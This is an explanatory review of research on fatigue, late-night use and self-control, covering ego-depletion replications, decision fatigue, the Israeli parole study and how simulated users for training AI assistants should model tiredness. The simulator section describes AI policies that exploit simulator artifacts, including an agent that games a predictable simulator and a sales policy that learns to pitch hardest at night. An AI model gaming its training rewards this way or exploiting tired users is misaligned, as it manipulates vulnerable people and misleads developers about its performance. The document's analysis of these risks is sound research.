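# Fatigue, Late-Night Use and Self-Control: When People Are Easier to Influence, and Whether Simulated Users Should Show It

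## Temporary states, self-control and simulated users

Many people believe that they are easier to persuade, and worse at stopping, when they are tired, distracted or up late. Psychologists have studied parts of this belief for decades, under several names and with mixed results. It now matters in practice to AI developers, who train and test their systems on simulated users and have to decide whether those users should ever get tired.

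Suppose a chatbot suggests a paid plan to the same person at 2 p.m. and again at 1 a.m., and she buys it only the second time. Her resistance may have weakened, but her situation may have changed too. *It's About Time* (2025) draws on 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, in which people used it for work at their desks during the day and asked it about philosophy, health and wellness on their phones at night. So the 1 a.m. suggestion probably reaches her on a different device, during a different kind of conversation, and she may have more use for the paid plan there.

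A developer who compares all the 2 p.m. users with all the 1 a.m. users has a worse problem, because they are not the same people. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) matched the chat histories of 766 people with their answers to a questionnaire on depressive symptoms. Those with at least moderate symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 23:00 and 04:59, compared with 9.7% for the others. The data could not show why, because insomnia, loneliness and shift work would all produce the same pattern. A chatbot's night-time users could therefore be easier to influence than its daytime users even if no individual becomes easier to influence at night. This is a composition effect, a difference between hours that arises because different people are active.

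Most suicides happen by day, when most people are awake. But *The Mind After Midnight* (Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis that adjusted for how many people were awake and found the risk three times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as at other times. That adjustment doesn't account for differences between the people awake at night and those awake by day, so hourly counts need a further correction.

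### Passing states and lasting traits

A window of susceptibility is a limited period in which the same message or offer affects a person more than at other times. Someone who buys whatever a chatbot offers at any hour has no such window, because they are always susceptible. To find a window, researchers must either test the same people both inside and outside the suspected period, or randomly assign people to one or the other.

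Self-control here means overriding an impulse or habit in favour of something one has reason to prefer. Psychologists long treated it mainly as a trait that some people have more of than others. Dang and Jia (2024), in *Is it time to move beyond trait self-control?*, collect evidence that it varies a good deal within one person. In one study, people rated their self-control every evening during three nine-day periods over six months. Differences between people accounted for less than 40% of the variation. In another study, of how hard people worked to resist a specific temptation in daily life, such differences accounted for 10%.

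This leaves plenty of room for passing states such as tiredness, but the rest of the variation also includes the effects of the kind of temptation, the setting, the strategy a person uses and measurement error. The trait is also hard to measure by asking people about it. Dang and Jia report that people whose credit-card debts exceeded a year's income rated their own self-control highest and did worst on tests of executive function, the mental abilities that include planning and holding back a response.

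### Five states that a late night can combine

The best-known theory is ego depletion, the hypothesis that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, half the participants spend a few minutes on a demanding task, often the Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The other half do an easy version, and then everyone does a second task that requires self-control. According to *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice*, depletion researchers have used first tasks as short as four minutes. Large replication attempts have found at best a small effect.

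Mental fatigue is tiredness and unwillingness to make an effort after long mental work. Researchers disagree about how long the work must last. *The Strength Model of Self-Control in Sport and Exercise Psychology* compares a depletion study that used a five-minute Stroop task, in which people name ink colours, with a fatigue study that used 90 minutes of demanding work. Some reviewers require at least 30 minutes before they call the result mental fatigue. But *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue* (Goodman, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which mental effort harmed later physical performance whether it had lasted more or less than half an hour, and it treats depletion and fatigue as one spectrum. The Stroop task was also the most common way of tiring people in the 72 studies it reviewed, so the same exercise can count as depletion in one laboratory and fatigue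 in another, depending on its length and the researchers' theory. The distinction is still useful here because a chatbot user at 1 a.m. has often had a long day, which is closer to the conditions in fatigue studies than to a five-minute task.

Cognitive load is the demand that a second, simultaneous task places on attention. Experimenters usually create it by having people keep a string of numbers or letters in mind while they do the task of interest. *Working memory and decision making in children with ADHD* applies this method to choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Load begins as soon as the second task does and ends with it, so someone who chats while half-watching a film is under load at any time of day.

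Sleep loss and time of day are harder to separate. Sleep loss means having slept too little (restriction) or not at all (deprivation). Time of day acts partly through the body clock. *Hemispheric efficiency during the day* describes a two-process model in which pressure to sleep builds for as long as a person stays awake, while a second process runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, peaking in the early evening and reaching its lowest point in the early morning. At 1 a.m., someone who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 18 hours, while a night nurse who got up at 5 p.m. has been awake for eight. Someone who slept only four hours last night is still short of sleep the following afternoon.

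People also differ in chronotype, the tendency to be most alert early or late in the day. *Chronotype, circadian rhythm, and psychiatric disorders* describes a synchrony effect, in which evening types do better on cognitive tests in the evening and morning types do better in the daytime. One in the morning is late for both types, but probably later for morning types.

Tubbs and colleagues hypothesize that being awake during the biological night is a distinct state, in which long waking and the low point of the body clock combine to worsen mood, distort how people anticipate rewards and weaken inhibition. Much of the evidence they cite on weakened inhibition comes from people whom researchers kept awake at night and tested during the day. According to *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, sleep loss and a disrupted body clock clearly impair alertness, but their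 effects on higher-order thinking are less clear, and studies of how time of day affects decision-making have conflicting results.

The woman with the paid plan could be in all five states at once: at the end of a working day, 18 hours awake, near the low point of her body clock, with the television on, and having just resisted a second glass of wine. If she then pays, we can't tell from the payment alone which state, if any, was responsible. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Turning off the television removes the load at once but doesn't make her less sleepy.

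### What counts as being influenced

The outcome matters as much as the state, and researchers have measured at least five. The first is performance on a control task, such as errors or reaction times on the Stroop test. It is easy to measure but the furthest from anything a chatbot does. The second is attitude change, a shift in what a person thinks of a proposal after reading a message about it, usually measured on a rating scale. The third is compliance, which means doing what someone asks, with or without believing that it is right. The fourth is false belief, in which the person comes to think, or even remember, something untrue. The fifth is failure to stop using a product. Use is compulsive when it continues against the user's wish to stop and causes harm, so heavy use alone does not qualify.

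Police interrogations show that compliance and false belief can occur separately. A suspect who signs a false confession to end an interview has complied, but may know that the statement is untrue. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* describes preliminary experiments in which sleep-deprived people were more likely to sign false statements, which is a finding about compliance. Stephen Miller, one of the Cardiff Three in a British murder case, had begun to doubt his own memory by his eighth police interview and said that he could have been at the scene. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* uses his case to illustrate false belief, and adds that such belief typically forms only after a delay and some easing of stress. If that is right, conditions that raise compliance in the moment need not raise false belief, and might even reduce it.

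A result about one outcome does not carry over to another without further evidence. An experiment in which tired people press the wrong button more often is weak evidence about whether they would accept a bad argument, and weaker evidence about whether they would close an app.

### Reading the sizes of effects

Cohen's d puts different measures on a common scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

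d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

An effect size d is easier to understand as the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other. With no difference, the chance is 50%. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it is about 52% at d = 0.06, 59% at d = 0.33 and 67% at d = 0.62. (The formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) For comparison, a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time, which corresponds to a d of roughly 2. The gap in night-time use that Sehgal and colleagues found has a d of 0.36, or about 60%, which is a real difference between the groups but a poor guide to any one person.

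Small effects need very large studies. An 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.62 at the usual significance threshold requires about 40 people per group, while a d of 0.06 requires around 4,400. In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams run the same procedure and pool their data, which lets them reach large samples and check whether an effect depends on one laboratory's methods. Preregistration means publicly fixing the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. It stops researchers from trying a dozen analyses and reporting only the one that worked, which can produce a sizeable d from noise.

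A Bayes factor helps readers judge whether a large study that found no significant effect is evidence that there is none. An ordinary significance test cannot settle this, since too little data can also produce a non-significant result. The Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 4 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are four times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one of the expected size, and a factor near 1 means that the data hardly favour either hypothesis. The factor multiplies the odds a reader gave "no effect" beforehand, not its probability, so a factor of 4 takes a reader who started at even odds to a probability of 80%, and one who started at four to one against to 50%. The factor also depends on what effect the researchers expected, so two teams can get different factors from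 the same data.

### Simulated users

A user simulator is a program that stands in for human users when an AI system is trained or tested. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and adjusts according to a numerical reward. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) explains that learning a conversation from scratch this way can take more attempts than real people could reasonably supply. This practical problem has long been the main reason for using simulators. Today the simulator is usually a large language model.

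*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the training loop. The simulator receives a goal that the assistant does not see, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The two exchange up to five rounds of messages, and two other language models then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The training algorithm uses this score as the reward. It changes the assistant's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation, so that replies from higher-scoring conversations become more likely. After many thousands of conversations the policy fits the simulator closely, but it may not fit people as well. Suh and colleagues trained assistants that differed only in the simulator they had practised on, and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a simulator that only played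 the part of a user won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance, while the one trained with a simulator tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

A simulator artifact is a feature of simulated users that real users lack and that a policy can learn to exploit. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that did this. They trained one customer-service agent against a simulator with its randomness turned down to make its replies very predictable, and another against a more varied version. The first agent earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. When the researchers tested it with a different language model playing the user, that agent's scores on retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply, even though it still appeared to do very well with the original simulator. *Neural Approaches to Conversational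 AI* (2018) had already warned that policies overfitted to one simulator may fail with another, or with people.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 user simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks, and finds that the simulators miss some real behaviours and produce others that real users don't show. Both errors matter for self-control. Suppose people really are easier to sell to at 1 a.m., but simulated users resist equally well at every hour. A developer who tests a sales assistant on those simulated users will miss the night-time problem, and customers will be the first to encounter it.

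Giving simulated users a weakness that real people lack does harm in training, because it rewards the policy for tactics that work only on simulated people. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, had language models continue real sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service, where records showed who had eventually paid. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real replies expressed resistance, against 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, real customers weighed the offer 45% of the time and simulated customers 75%. The study covers one service, and a language model did the labelling, though the main gap between buyers and non-buyers remained when Chen used a labelling model from another family. A policy trained on such customers would learn to pitch more than it should. If a developer also made them give in after midnight, an effect that real people do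 not show, the policy would learn to sell hardest at that time.

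## Ego depletion and the attempts to replicate it

The theory of ego depletion began when the social psychologist Roy Baumeister noticed, while reading other people's research, that self-control seemed to get worse with continued use, as he recalls in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*. Navy personnel watching sonar screens could not keep up their attention indefinitely, even though a missed submarine might kill them. People who tried to diet and give up smoking at the same time did badly at both. These findings suggested that self-control might run on some kind of energy. In 1998 Baumeister and three colleagues named the effect ego depletion in homage to Freud, who had thought of the self as made partly of energy (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016).

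This claim, known as the resource or strength model, is stronger than the everyday observation that people get tired. It holds that all acts of self-control, however different, draw on one limited resource, and that a few minutes' use noticeably depletes it. If this is right, someone who has just refused a plate of biscuits should give up sooner on a geometry puzzle.

### The two-task experiment

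Carter and McCullough call the standard test of ego depletion the sequential task paradigm. Researchers randomly assign participants to a demanding or an easy first task, then give everyone the same second task. The depletion effect is how much worse the demanding group does on the second task than the easy group. Participants usually also rate how difficult, effortful, tiring and frustrating the first task was. Researchers use these ratings as a manipulation check, to test whether the demanding version really was more demanding.

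One of the oldest first tasks is crossing out letters. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Dang, 2016), a commentary on a study of the same name, describes the procedure. The depletion group first crosses out every e in a text, which builds a habit. They then switch to a more complicated rule that requires leaving some e's alone, so they have to keep overriding the habit. The control group crosses out every e throughout.

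Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contains more disciplined people, but it can't guarantee that the two versions of the task differ only in how much self-control they require. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, point out that crossing out every e for a quarter of an hour is boring, and that coping with boredom takes self-control too. If so, the control group is also somewhat depleted, and the experiment will understate the effect.

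### An average of 0.62, and the case that it was inflated

In *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled the published experiments. The 83 studies contained 198 separate tests, and their average effect was d = 0.62.

An average of published studies can be misleading if a study's results affect whether it is published. Suppose that the true effect is zero and many researchers test for it with 30 people in each group. In a study of that size, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least 0.52. If journals publish only the significant results that favour the theory, the published average will exceed 0.52 even though there is no effect.

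Carter and McCullough looked for signs of this in the 2010 data. One sign is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to get published. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they concluded that after allowing for such bias, the data did not support an effect meaningfully different from zero. In 2015 they and two colleagues published a second analysis, which used stricter rules about which tasks counted and included unpublished studies. They found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardized test. For every other kind of second task, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

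Baumeister considers it absurd to attribute hundreds of positive findings to luck. He argues that chance would produce results in both directions equally often, yet hardly any published study shows people doing better after a demanding task. The argument depends on journals publishing every result. A researcher who gets the reverse of what a theory clearly predicts will probably conclude that something went wrong with the experiment, and may not publish it, so the published studies could easily favour positive findings. A few studies have nonetheless reported reversals among people who believe that exertion is energizing.

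The corrections are also uncertain, because they infer the missing studies from the pattern of the available ones. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* avoided this problem by looking for the effect in data from Many Labs 3, a large replication project, and did not find it. Other teams ran new experiments in many laboratories at once.

### Three tests with brief first tasks

Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, who had both worked on the 2010 meta-analysis, led the first of these, published in 2016. Twenty-three laboratories tested 2,141 people with a computer procedure from a 2014 study. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes the two tasks. In the first, which lasted seven and a half minutes, participants pressed a button whenever a word on the screen contained the letter e, but those in the depletion group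 had to hold back if the e was near another vowel. In the second, participants saw sets of three digits and pressed the number key for the odd one out. This is easier when the digit's value matches its position, as with the 2 in 121, than when it doesn't, as with the 2 in 112.

The effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.07 to 0.15. Discover Magazine reported that two laboratories found a significant depletion effect and a third found a significant effect in the opposite direction. According to Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, all but one of the laboratories had predicted that they would find an effect.

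The second test, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021), used two tasks that had recently produced an effect of nearly 0.5 in a single preregistered experiment. Twelve laboratories contributed 1,775 participants. The depletion group did a Stroop task of 256 words, three-quarters of which conflicted with their ink colour, while the control group did a version in which word and ink always matched. Everyone then did an antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and draws the eye. A twentieth of a second after the sign disappears, a letter appears briefly on the other side. People who can't stop themselves looking at the flash tend to miss the letter.

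The depletion group made slightly more errors (d = 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19) and was slower, also with d = 0.10. Only one of the 12 laboratories found a significant difference in errors on its own. When the researchers removed 340 people whose answers were no better than guesses, the effect on reaction time rose to 0.16, while the effect on errors, the main outcome, stayed at 0.10. They had not preregistered this exclusion, so 0.10 is the better figure to use.

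The third test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), was the largest, with 36 laboratories testing 3,531 people. Supporters of the theory helped to design it. Kathleen Vohs has written about ego depletion with Baumeister for many years, and experts on depletion proposed the tasks. The participating laboratories then rated the tasks and chose between them.

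Twenty of the laboratories used pen and paper. Their participants crossed out e's for seven minutes to form the habit, then continued for eight more minutes with either the same rule or a harder one. Next they tried to trace figures without lifting the marker or going over a line twice, and rang a bell when they wanted to stop. Two of the three figures were impossible, which let the researchers measure persistence. The other 16 laboratories had people write about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid every word containing an A or an N. Participants then took the Cognitive Estimation Test, which requires sensible guesses about things few people know, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

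Across both procedures the effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one of roughly 0.3, which Vohs and colleagues chose because it was about halfway between the results of the 2010 meta-analysis and the 2016 replication. This Bayes factor is evidence against an effect of 0.3, but the data are much weaker evidence against one of 0.08, the same analysis's best estimate assuming some effect exists. The clearest hint of depletion came from the tracing task, where the depletion group gave up after 985 seconds on average and the control group after 1,012 (d = 0.15). The number of attempts did not differ significantly between the groups.

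Vohs and colleagues also lost far more data than they expected. Their preregistered rules excluded 30% of participants, mostly for making too many errors in the crossing-out task, being tested in a foreign language or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but the Bayes factor was inconclusive. In another analysis that they had not fully specified in advance, the effect was larger among people who said the first task had tired them.

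Weighting these three results by their precision gives an average of about 0.07, with an interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.12. This is only a rough guide because the tasks differ so much, but it suggests that a few minutes of self-control may have a real effect, about a ninth the size of the one the 2010 meta-analysis reported.

### What happens when the first task is long

Junhua Dang, who had led the 12-laboratory test, suspected that its first task was too short. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) replaced that task with 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding antisaccade task. The second task was Go/No-Go, in which people press a key for most signals and must hold back for a few. In 14 samples with 2,078 participants, some tested in laboratories and some online, the effects ranged from d = 0.31 to d = 0.35. Results varied little between samples, and the data were more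 than 700 times more probable if there was an effect than if there was none.

| Test | First task | Second task | Participants | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 23 laboratories | Letter-e button task, 7.5 minutes | Odd digit out | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 2021, 12 laboratories | Stroop task, under 10 minutes | Antisaccade | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| 2021, 20 of 36 laboratories | Crossing out e's, 15 minutes | Tracing figures | 1,852 (1,216 analysed) | 0.12 |
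| 2021, 16 of 36 laboratories | Writing without A or N, 5 minutes | Estimation questions | 1,679 (1,245 analysed) | 0.01 |
| 2025, 14 samples | Antisaccade, 30 to 40 minutes | Go/No-Go | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

In the table, the tests with longer tasks show more depletion, but the tasks themselves also differ, so duration may not explain the whole gap. A better test would vary time on task within a single experiment, as *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) did online. People alternated between two tasks. One was a number version of the Stroop task, in which either 50% or 10% of the trials involved conflict. The other was a global-local task, which typically asks people to identify either a large shape or the small shapes that make it up. If self-control drains with use, the people with more conflict trials should have fallen further behind on the global-local task as the session went on.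 The experiment found no evidence of this.

The null result is compatible with the positive one, since both versions of the number task involved some conflict and effort and may have tired people about equally. But the null result counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which each extra act of self-control leaves a little less capacity for the next.

### Vindication or ordinary fatigue

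Baumeister thinks the 2025 result should settle the matter. He counts two complete and two partial successes among the multi-laboratory tests, and knows of at most one or two findings in social psychology with a better record. He also cites preregistered experiments and workplace studies, such as those finding that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked within the theory and later became one of its best-known critics, accepts the result too. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls it about as convincing as results in psychology get. But he reads it as evidence of fatigue, which researchers had studied for a century before anyone spoke of ego depletion. The theory's new idea was that a special resource runs down within minutes. If it takes 40 minutes of hard work to produce the effect, the theory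 no longer adds anything new. More than 1,000 studies have used the brief method, on subjects from prejudice to impulse buying, and Inzlicht holds that the new result doesn't validate any of them. Each claim needs a fresh test with a longer first task and about 320 participants.

Inzlicht and Baumeister both overstate the record in places. Inzlicht writes that the large replications found nothing, which leaves out the small positive result from 12 laboratories. Baumeister writes that this same test "worked beautifully", though its effect was 0.10 and 11 of the 12 laboratories could not individually detect an effect on errors. He also complains that an editor had Vohs and colleagues bury their successful analysis in an online supplement. The details are in the supplement, but the abstract reports the result, an effect of 0.08 in the full sample. The analysis with exclusions also carries more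 weight, because Vohs and colleagues committed to it before they saw the data.

Baumeister and Inzlicht disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Baumeister now describes ego depletion as a kind of fatigue, and Inzlicht welcomes the convergence. They still differ over the older literature, and there Inzlicht has the better argument. If a brief task has an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, a study needs some 3,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. An experiment with a few dozen people per group that found a large effect after five minutes of self-control was therefore probably reporting noise, whether or not 40 minutes of self-control has a real effect. The same doubt applies to the persuasion experiments that used brief tasks.

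A few brief tasks may have a larger effect than that. Dang and colleagues cite two preregistered experiments, with over 1,000 people in total, in which writing an essay under restrictions produced an effect of 0.20. This is the strongest evidence that short tasks can matter, but the effect is only about a third of 0.62.

Baumeister is right that anyone who said "there is nothing there" now has to explain a d of about 0.33. But that result does not show that a resource exists, since nobody measured one. Both tasks in the study also required people to suppress a quick response to something on a screen. Participants could have worn out that skill, or lost patience with screens, without losing any general capacity for self-control. The 1998 theory predicts that they would also be worse at something different, such as turning down food.

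### Were the participants ever depleted?

Baumeister's main defence against the failed replications is that they never tested the theory, because they never got anyone into the depleted state.

This complaint is reasonable for the 2016 test. The procedure skipped the stage in which people form the habit of responding to every e, so the depletion group had less of a habit to override. Dang reanalysed the data and found that the two groups had reported almost the same tiredness (d = 0.07). Even in the depletion group, only the rating for effort passed the midpoint of the scale. Dang also found that people in the depletion group who had rated the first task as effortful did worse on the digit task, while effort made no significant difference in the control group.

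The last finding is weaker than it looks because nobody randomly assigned people to find the task effortful. People who struggle with one hard computer task are likely to struggle with the next, and an easy version would not identify them. The pattern could therefore appear without depletion. Effort was also the only one of the four ratings Dang tried that gave a significant result.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis reply that their first task lasted about as long as the first tasks in many earlier experiments that reported an effect. If seven and a half minutes is too short to deplete anyone, many of the studies behind the figure of 0.62 didn't deplete anyone either, and their positive results need another explanation.

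Baumeister also blames the use of computers, and notes that the few successful multi-laboratory replications in social psychology mostly involved live personal interaction. The later tests don't fit this explanation well. The crossing-out procedure that Vohs and colleagues used included a habit-forming stage and was done with a marker on paper, with an experimenter in the room, but its effect was a non-significant 0.12. The one multi-laboratory test with a sizeable effect used two tasks of the kind people do on a screen, and ran partly online.

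The results from the writing task are harder to explain by saying that the first task was too easy. People who had to write without the letters A and N rated the task as far more difficult and effortful than the control group did, with a d of 3.09. A difference that large means that nearly everyone in one group scores above nearly everyone in the other. Yet the effect on the second task was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12.

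Englert and Bertrams accept that the writing task demanded self-control but object to the second task, the Cognitive Estimation Test, which was designed to help identify conditions such as dementia. It awards points for answers close to those of a small comparison sample, whether or not they are true, and someone who irons shirts every week has an advantage on the question about how long ironing takes. They conclude that the test does not measure self-control and that this half of the project therefore can't count for or against the theory. The objection is serious, but depletion researchers had used the test before with positive results, and it was among the tasks that experts on depletion proposed for this project.

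A defender could also reply that effort is the wrong check, since a task can be hard without being tiring. Over both procedures, the difference in reported tiredness was only 0.24. This fits both the idea that depletion is fatigue and the larger effects among people who felt tired. But in the 2016 data, ratings of effort predicted poor performance and ratings of tiredness did not, while in the 2021 data tiredness predicted it and effort did not. If researchers can decide after seeing the results which feeling marks depletion, they can usually find one that fits the theory. How people feel is also a poor guide to how they will perform. Francis, Milyavskaya and colleagues, in *Development of a within subject repeated measures ego depletion paradigm*, ran 12 studies with 754 people, who reliably reported lower energy and worse mood after depleting tasks than after periods of recovery. Effects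 on performance have been much harder to reproduce.

Lurquin and Miyake (2017), in *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis*, trace these arguments to a gap in the theory. Researchers often justify calling a task depleting because it depleted people in an earlier study, which is circular. Some teams have used multiplying three-digit numbers as the depleting task, while others have used it as the easy control. The strength model also does not specify how much of the resource a task consumes or how low the level must fall before performance suffers. Lurquin and Miyake suggest measuring effort independently, for example by pupil dilation, and showing in separate research that two tasks draw on the same ability before pairing them.

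Whether the defence is fair depends on when someone makes it. A team that announces in advance how tired its participants must be, and then fails to tire them, has not tested the theory, and a critic should accept that. The same rule would have to apply to successful experiments, most of which also used short tasks. If the only sign that people were not depleted is that they performed well, no result could ever count against the theory. Dang and colleagues took a better course in their 2025 test by stating what they thought was wrong with the earlier experiments, changing it, and making a prediction that could have failed.

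### Running out, saving up or losing interest

The earliest version of the theory treated self-control as a fuel, so using some on one task left too little for the next. Some researchers thought the fuel might be blood sugar, but the finding that a few minutes of self-control lowers blood sugar has not replicated consistently.

Researchers can test the fuel account by offering incentives. If depleted people have too little fuel, offering them money should not help much. According to Baumeister, however, depleted people performed well again when they had a good reason to try, such as money, and were more depleted afterwards.

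Baumeister therefore moved to a second account, in which people conserve a resource that is still far from empty. Baumeister and Vohs suggest that the brain monitors how fast it is using energy and cuts back when the rate is unsustainable. It releases more energy when the current task has priority, when demands are exceptionally high or when a chance to recover is near. This account predicts that an incentive restores performance but leaves the person more depleted afterwards, just as a tired runner can sprint for a prize but has little energy left after it.

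A third account involves no resource. Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed in *What Is Ego Depletion?* (2012) that exerting self-control shifts a person's motivation and attention. As Dang and colleagues summarize the idea, effortful control is unpleasant and the unpleasantness builds up, so people become more eager to avoid further effort and more drawn to things they enjoy. On this view, people stop when the unpleasantness of continuing outweighs what the task is worth to them. A large enough incentive should then restore performance, while a small one might do nothing.

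These predictions rule out the idea that the energy has run out, but they hardly distinguish between the other two accounts. A person who works hard for a reward has done more unpleasant work, so the next task should feel even more burdensome, and both accounts therefore predict the later slump that Baumeister describes. Lurquin and Miyake argue that the conservation account can fit any data, because it can explain poor performance by depleted people as saving energy and good performance as a decision to use it. To be testable, the account would have to specify beforehand how large an incentive makes people use the reserve and how large the later slump will be.

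Vohs and colleagues asked people how motivated they had been on the second task and how much they had wanted to do well. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, and the data strongly favoured no difference. This is weak evidence against the motivational account, because performance also barely differed between the groups, so there was little for a loss of motivation to explain. Asking about motivation would be more informative in an experiment with a clear effect on performance.

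Another account attributes the effect to beliefs about willpower. An experiment with 60 people, published in 2010, found depletion only in those who thought of willpower as limited. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, describe that experiment's statistical evidence as shaky and set out to replicate it. The larger projects give the idea little support. Beliefs about willpower made no significant difference in the test with 36 laboratories. In the test with 12, they made a difference to reaction times but not to errors, and that difference disappeared once the researchers removed people who seemed to be guessing.

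The most informative evidence about what changes after hard work comes from *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* (2020), which reports four preregistered studies with 686 people. Each participant did both a very demanding and an undemanding first task, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. The second task was the Stroop task. Instead of just counting errors, they fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each possible answer. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence for the right answer builds up. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because a person with widely spaced boundaries waits for more evidence before answering. In the simplest version, with the noise set to 1 and a start halfway between the boundaries:

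error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

In an invented example, a person with a drift rate of v = 1 and caution of a = 2 makes errors 12% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds to decide. If caution falls to 1.5, errors rise to 18% and decision time drops to 0.48 seconds. If the drift rate falls to 0.75 instead, errors also rise to 18%, but decision time increases to 0.85 seconds. A researcher therefore needs decision times as well as error rates to tell whether a person has become less cautious or is thinking more slowly.

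After the demanding task, people were less cautious, but their drift rate did not fall. The more effort they felt they had made, the less cautious they became. Their inhibition, the ability to hold back the wrong response when a word and its ink color conflict, was no worse on the usual Stroop measures or in models built for conflict tasks. If hard work used up the resource for overriding impulses, inhibition should have worsened. The study concludes that people had disengaged and lost interest in making further effort, which fits the motivational account well. It also fits the conservation account, since someone saving energy would also respond less cautiously.

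Weaker inhibition could make a tired person facing a persuasive message give in to something they are trying to resist, while less caution could make them decide too soon. These studies measured only answers to a Stroop task, so they didn't test either effect.

The 2025 result shows people doing worse after long work on Go/No-Go, a standard test of inhibition. That seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the larger effect after 30 to 40 minutes may also come from haste. Someone can press the key on a no-go signal because they tried to stop and failed, or because they answered before taking in which signal it was, and a combined performance score can't separate the two.

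## Fatigue after hours of work

Much of the evidence on fatigue after hours of work comes from people who make decisions for a living. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) define decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. If so, tired people should fall back on whatever takes the least thought, such as a default setting or their usual answer.

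If tired people are more likely to accept defaults, whoever sets the default gains from their tiredness. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) cites a study of German car buyers who chose their car's features in sequence. They accepted the manufacturer's default more often later in the sequence, particularly after choosing among many alternatives. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding about voters, who were more likely to choose the status quo the more ballot items they had already decided. A company could exploit this without any persuasive message by asking customers for a dozen trivial preferences and leaving an expensive, pre-ticked extra until last.

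### The Israeli parole decisions

The best-known evidence is Danziger and colleagues' study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges took the easy option of leaving prisoners where they were. Favourable rulings did take more work. They lasted 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for refusals, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long.

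This explanation works only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who had worse chances anyway, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but according to *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016), they did not report whether the decline became smaller.

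The size of the effect is also suspicious. Glöckner converts it to Cohen's d through the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

d ≈ ln(odds ratio) / 1.81

A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to an odds ratio of 35 and a d of 1.96, about as large as the difference in height between men and women. In Nautilus, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large and that psychologists should stop citing the finding. The size is a good reason to look for another cause, but fatigue could still have a smaller effect as well.

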